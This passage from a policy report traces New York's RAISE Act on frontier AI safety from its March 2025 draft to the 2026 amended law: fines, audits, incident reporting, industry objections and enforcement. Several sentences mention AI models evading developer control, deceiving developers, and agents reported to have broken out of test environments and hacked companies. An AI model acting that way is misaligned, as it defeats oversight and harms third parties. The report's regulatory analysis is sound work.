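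The Attorney General could also seek up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee. Bores said this was the usual figure in New York law and "nothing compared to the resources here". He would have preferred a much higher one, but an attempt to raise penalties in child-labour cases had failed the previous year. The sum would have been small compensation for a well-paid researcher who lost a job, so the injunction was the more useful remedy. The June 2025 text left out both the whistleblower section and the audit.

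### Fines and court orders

Only the Attorney General could sue for the bill's fines. The maximum fine for a first violation of section 1421 was 5% of the total compute cost of training the developer's frontier models, and 15% for any later violation. A developer that had spent $100 million on that compute could be fined up to $5 million for a first violation and $15 million for a later one.

The percentages applied to all the developer's frontier models together, even if the violation concerned only one. Rinehart wrote that firms could face fines of $5 million to $15 million, but those are the limits for a developer that had just reached $100 million in total spending. Bores agreed with Labenz in May that the maximum was $30 million, a figure that does not appear in the March 2025 text. He may have been thinking of a redraft, since the New York State Senate's copy of the first amended Senate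 version has fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million.

Each year, the developer had to send the Attorney General its updated total compute cost with the audit report. The maximum fine was based on that figure, so reporting a lower cost would lower the maximum. The bill prohibited knowingly false statements in these documents, and the auditor was supposed to check compliance with the reporting rule, but the fine for understating the cost was also a percentage of the reported cost. The text provided no other basis for fining a new developer that broke the rules before reporting a cost.

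The text set the same maximum penalty for a late incident report as for a dangerous release. For a first violation, a developer that had spent $1 billion on training could pay up to $50 million either for reporting a theft after 73 hours or for deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass death. If the dangerous release came first, the limit for the late report could rise to $150 million, because the text did not require the second violation to resemble the first. A court could have imposed less than the maximum and would presumably have treated the two cases very differently, but the text did not list any factors for it to weigh.

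The court could also issue an injunction or a declaration of what the law required. An order to stop deploying a flagship model could have cost a developer far more than a fine of 5% of its training costs, so the threat of an injunction was probably the stronger deterrent.

Two further rules were meant to stop developers from escaping liability. The first voided any contract term that waived liability under the act, or shifted it to customers in exchange for access to the developer's products. For example, a developer could not have made its users agree to pay its fines.

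The second required courts to disregard affiliated companies' corporate structure and hold the companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged that structure to limit or avoid liability, and it would frustrate recovery of a penalty. A parent company could not have protected itself by placing its models in a subsidiary with no money.

Bores modelled this system on cybersecurity law. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, an opinion article supporting the June 2025 text, he explained that companies in New York that hold consumer data must take reasonable security measures and report breaches, and that the Attorney General can sue those that fail to do so. He noted that the state had won lawsuits and settlements under those rules without driving Wall Street away. The precedent is good evidence that companies can operate under such duties, but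 weaker evidence that the Attorney General could enforce the bill's duties, because a stolen customer database is easier to identify than an increased risk of catastrophe.

### The industry associations' letter

On 12 May 2025, eight organisations, including the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Business Software Alliance, wrote to the legislature's leaders to oppose the bill. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, also signed the letter, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

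They wrote that the bill penalised the resources that drive research by tying fines to a company's total spending on computing and its "personnel headcount". They were right that the main fines depended on computing, although a developer paid nothing unless it broke the law. A developer with efficient training methods would have faced a lower maximum fine than a wasteful rival for releasing an equally dangerous model. They were wrong about headcount, since hiring more people would not have raised the $10,000 penalty, which applied to each employee who suffered retaliation.

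The associations also objected that developers would be responsible for harm that other people caused by misusing a model, including through applications built on it. They compared this to holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road. The March 2025 text required developers to test for misuse but fined them only for breaking the bill's rules. A closer comparison would be requiring a manufacturer to crash-test its cars and not sell any that are unreasonably dangerous.

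The March 2025 text required an annual audit, but the audit did not have to precede a release, and the text had no approval process. In their letter, the associations nonetheless treated the audit as part of a "pre-deployment" regime and warned that developers might need approval before releasing or updating a model. Their concern for New York's more than 2,000 AI start-ups was also mostly misplaced, given the $100 million threshold.

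Critics had a stronger case when they warned that the bill would regulate developers anywhere in the country, whatever their ties to New York. The March 2025 text contained no clause limiting it to models with a connection to the state. Bores said in May that it applied to companies that wanted access to New York's market. The first amended version covered only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

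### The estimate of one full-time employee

When the Assembly debated the June 2025 text, Bores repeatedly answered complaints about the burden by citing an opposition memo that, he said, estimated compliance would require one full-time employee. The source was almost certainly Rinehart's article of 11 June, the day before the vote, though some listeners took the estimate as an admission by the AI developers.

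Rinehart asked several leading language models to read the bill and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At about 2,000 working hours a year, the first-year work would take between half and nearly one and a half full-time employees. Rinehart described the percentage fines and the audits, so the estimate was for the March 2025 text. By the time Bores cited it, the bill no longer required audits, so compliance should have taken less work.

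Bores used the language models' estimates to argue that the burden was small, while Rinehart thought their wide range showed how unpredictable the cost could be. Rinehart's earlier research had found that language models often came close to official cost estimates for other AI bills but projected higher continuing costs. That gives the method some support, but the estimates were guesses about work that no company had yet done, and Bores gave them more weight than they deserved.

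His conclusion about paperwork is still hard to dispute. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, a company that had spent over $100 million on computing could afford the ten or fifteen compliance staff it would then need. The estimate of staff hours does not cover the associations' larger worries, which were delayed releases and legal uncertainty.

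## What became of the original provisions, April 2025 to December 2026

The sponsors amended the RAISE Act twice in June 2025 before it passed. The chapter amendment of 2026 then repealed that version and replaced it with one based on a California law. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents stayed through every change, but the final law applies it to far fewer incidents than the March 2025 text did.

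| Provision | March 2025 text | June 2025 text | Law after the chapter amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same | Over 10^26 operations, at any cost |
| Distilled models | Covered at any cost | Covered above $5 million | No separate rule |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Same | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
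| Bar on deployments that create unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | To the Attorney General | To the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | To an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fines, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of training costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
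| Injunctions | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Limited to models with a link to New York | No | Yes | Yes |

### The amended prints

Open States' *S 6953* (2025), a record of the Senate bill's progress, dates the first amended print to 3 June and the second to 9 June. By the second print, 40 Assembly members had joined Bores as sponsors.

The first print already had the fixed fines and the clause limiting the bill to models with a link to New York. That clause probably excluded few important models, since a developer that lets New Yorkers use a model online has arguably deployed it there.

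The first print probably kept the outside audit too, since the Consumer Technology Association objected in its memorandum on that version that there were too few auditors. The second print had neither the audit nor the whistleblower section. An Assembly press release that June still mentioned third-party review, but the text that passed did not require it. In the copy printed by the New York State Assembly, outsiders have only a minor role. For example, test records had to be detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests.

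Several less prominent rules also disappeared. A company training its first covered model no longer had to publish a plan beforehand. The June 2025 text dropped the provisions that voided contracts shifting liability to customers and required courts to disregard corporate structures built to avoid penalties. Developers no longer had to report their computing costs each year, because fines were no longer based on those costs.

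The new maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The old formula, 5% and 15% of training costs, gave the same amounts for a developer that had spent $200 million. The maximums doubled for a developer that had spent $100 million, but fell from $50 million and $150 million for one that had spent $1 billion. The March limits would also have risen with each new model, while the June limits were fixed. The June text also tied the size of a fine to the severity of the violation, which was a clear improvement.

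Developers now had to send their safety protocols and incident reports to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services as well as to the Attorney General. This made sense because the Attorney General can sue a developer after an attack but would not normally organise the emergency response.

The $5 million minimum for distilled models exempted the cheapest ones from developers' duties. A change to the definition of compute cost could have mattered more. The June text counted only the "final training run", whereas the March text had referred to training in general. If a developer spent $70 million on trial runs and $90 million on the final one, the Attorney General could have argued under the March wording that the model cost $160 million. The June wording reduced that to $90 million, which was too low for the model to count as a frontier model.

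The amendments also narrowed the definition of critical harm. Harm caused by a model acting on its own now counted only if the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention", where the March text had said "limited". If a person misused a model, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. But other changes added to developers' obligations, requiring their tests to cover whether a model could evade the control of its developer or user, and whether running it with more computing power would increase the danger.

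### Passage on 12 June 2025

The Assembly passed the bill by 119 votes to 22 and the Senate by 58 to 1. Bores said that developers had promised to keep people safe and that the bill "simply ensures that they keep their promises" (MLex, *New York lawmakers announce passage of frontier AI safety bill*, 2025).

Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared the bill to seatbelts and airbags in a car carrying a child. The comparison is loose, because seatbelts protect one passenger in an ordinary crash and the bill dealt only with disasters. His press release also repeated Bores's earlier argument that the law should hold companies to their voluntary safety plans, and gave the theft of a dangerous model by a malicious actor as an example of what developers would have to disclose.

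Bores's description fits the safety protocol better than the ban on deployment. The ban would have applied to a model that a court would consider unreasonably risky even if the developer had never promised to withhold it.

### SB 53 and the December negotiation

The Senate sent the bill to Hochul on 9 December 2025, almost six months after the vote. Newsom had signed Wiener's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Unlike the New York bill, the California law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

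Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless the legislature replaced its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. City & State (2025) called her proposal "a complete rewrite" and reported that negotiations initially stalled because she treated it as her best offer and legislators could not accept weakening the bill so much. Legislative leaders then won some changes, and she signed the June 2025 text on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would replace most of it.

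In her signing memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That was a fair criticism of the bar on deployment, which did not define "unreasonable", but a weaker reason to replace the rest of the bill, since the California model also lets developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

The memorandum also covered models that an unrelated company had modified. According to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting an incident with such a model could describe the limits of its knowledge. New York Law Journal (2025) interpreted this as a way for companies to hedge their liability. The chapter amendment contains no such clause, though it lets developers amend their reports and argue that someone else was responsible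 for a harm.

Legislators introduced the amendment in January 2026. It passed its second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Alston & Bird, another law firm, had said the original act would take effect on 19 March, 90 days after the governor signed it. The June 2025 text, including its bar on deployment, therefore appears to have been in force for eight days before the amendment moved the start to 1 January 2027. There is no sign that the Attorney General enforced it.

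### Who the final law covers

The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), defines a frontier model only by the number of operations used to train it. The rental price of chips therefore no longer affects whether the law covers a model. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original training run. The text has no clause on distillation, so the law does not cover a cheap copy of a rival's model unless training the copy took more than 10^26 operations.

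A developer now has the full set of duties only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This protects small companies more directly than a test of training costs, but it also lightens the duties of well-funded start-ups with no revenue. A start-up that raised $2 billion from investors and spent $300 million training a model would have been a large developer under both the March and June texts. Under the final law, it must publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, but it need not publish a safety framework.

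The start-up also risks little by neglecting the duties it does have, because the act's fines for missing reports and false statements apply only to large frontier developers. The exemption for academic research has also narrowed and now covers only colleges and universities in New York State.

### What developers must do under the final law

Large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which replaces the safety and security protocol. It must describe in detail how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, protect unreleased model weights and use third parties to assess risks. SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to these matters, so New York's requirement to describe them "in detail" may produce fuller documents. The provision on third parties is the closest the law comes to the original audit requirement,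 but the law does not require a yearly inspection or an independent report.

The bar on deployment and the separate duty to put "appropriate safeguards" in place are gone. The state can instead fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. If a company's framework commits it to withholding any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons, releasing such a model could be a violation, but the same release might be lawful under a framework with a looser limit. The March 2025 text would have let a court judge the risk itself.

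In one respect, the final law gives the state more information than Bores's original bill would have. Large developers must send the new office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The March text covered internal use but did not require regular reports about it.

"Catastrophic risk" replaces "critical harm", and the threshold for deaths and serious injuries has fallen from 100 people to more than 50. The crash with 87 passengers that Assemblymember Blumencranz raised in debate would now meet the threshold, if a model brought the plane down in one of the listed ways. Those ways now include a model escaping the control of its developer or user. But autonomous conduct counts only if it is a cyberattack or amounts to murder, assault, extortion or theft, whereas the March text referred to crimes throughout the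 penal law. The harm must also come from a single incident, and a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

The final law keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline, but its narrower definition of an incident weakens the requirement. Under the March and June texts, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, such a theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The theft described in Gounardes's press release would therefore not qualify by itself, even if the thief could use the model to make a weapon. Once somebody has been hurt, a report within 72 hours may be too late to prevent the worst of the damage.

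Loss of control likewise counts only if it causes death or injury, though a model's deception of its developer can sometimes count without either. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes several cases that year in which AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. The original wording, which covered failed technical controls and unrequested autonomous behaviour, would have fitted such cases much better, provided they showed an increased risk of critical harm.

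If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the state's freedom of information law does not apply to the reports. From 2028, however, the office will give the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised information about the incident reports.

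### Did the sponsors save the bill?

The maximum fines fell to a tenth of those in the June text. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the $1 million limit for a first violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. The final law also no longer lets the Attorney General seek an injunction to stop a dangerous deployment, though other New York law may still allow one.

The sponsors nevertheless presented the signing as a victory. Their press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), said the act set "a new floor for AI safety" despite millions of dollars in lobbying. The terms that went beyond California's SB 53 partly support that claim. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. The penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million in New York, compared with $1 million for any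 violation in California. Large developers must also register with New York and pay for its oversight.

The new office's power to make rules may be the most important gain. The office can consider requiring more information after an incident than the short statement the original bill called for. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with SB 53, which doesn't give its oversight agency such broad rulemaking power.

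New York Law Journal argued that the act does not go substantively further than California's SB 53. This is largely right about developers' main safety duties, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that the act lacks the California law's whistleblower protections. The sponsors had already removed the bill's own whistleblower protections and its audit requirement by the time it passed. Hochul's negotiation then removed the bar on deployment and sharply narrowed incident reporting.

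"Gutted" fairly describes what happened to the provisions meant to stop a dangerous release or reveal a danger early. It is too strong for the act as a whole if the act's purpose was to make companies keep their promises, as Bores said in June, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework.

### The law's position in December 2026

The law is still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. On 21 September, Hochul announced the first full-time employee of the new Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT), deputy director Marc Gilman, who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November. Bot Mutiny reported that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company the law covers. The office must eventually publish a list of registered developers.

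On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's office, would lead it, and hiring was under way. James's office also has a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development, but the portal does not restore the protections against retaliation in Bores's original bill.

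Neither Bot Mutiny nor EconoTimes mentions any regulations from DIGIT. DIGIT's first rules could determine how much detail a framework needs and what developers must disclose after an incident. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

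Other ideas from the earlier debate have returned outside the act. Hochul said in September that the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", similar to the shutdown requirement that Bores had left out when he adapted SB 1047. *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* (Daws, 2026) reports that the state launched a research centre at Binghamton University in November to test frontier systems independently. The RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre access to their models, so it does not replace the dropped audit requirement.

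The bill also had political consequences for Bores. Leading the Future, a super PAC network backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against him, and he lost the June 2026 congressional primary to Lasher, a co-sponsor of the bill.

The federal government remains the main outside threat to the law. Eight days before Hochul signed the act, President Trump issued an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine considered the New York and California laws possible "prime targets". Canceling a state law would take a court ruling or federal legislation, so the order cannot do it alone. In September a White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hurt American innovation, but Spangler's article mentions no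 lawsuit against the RAISE Act.

Under the act, DIGIT may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of New York's if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent and the developers send copies of their reports to the state. No such federal standard existed when Davis Polk reviewed the final law.
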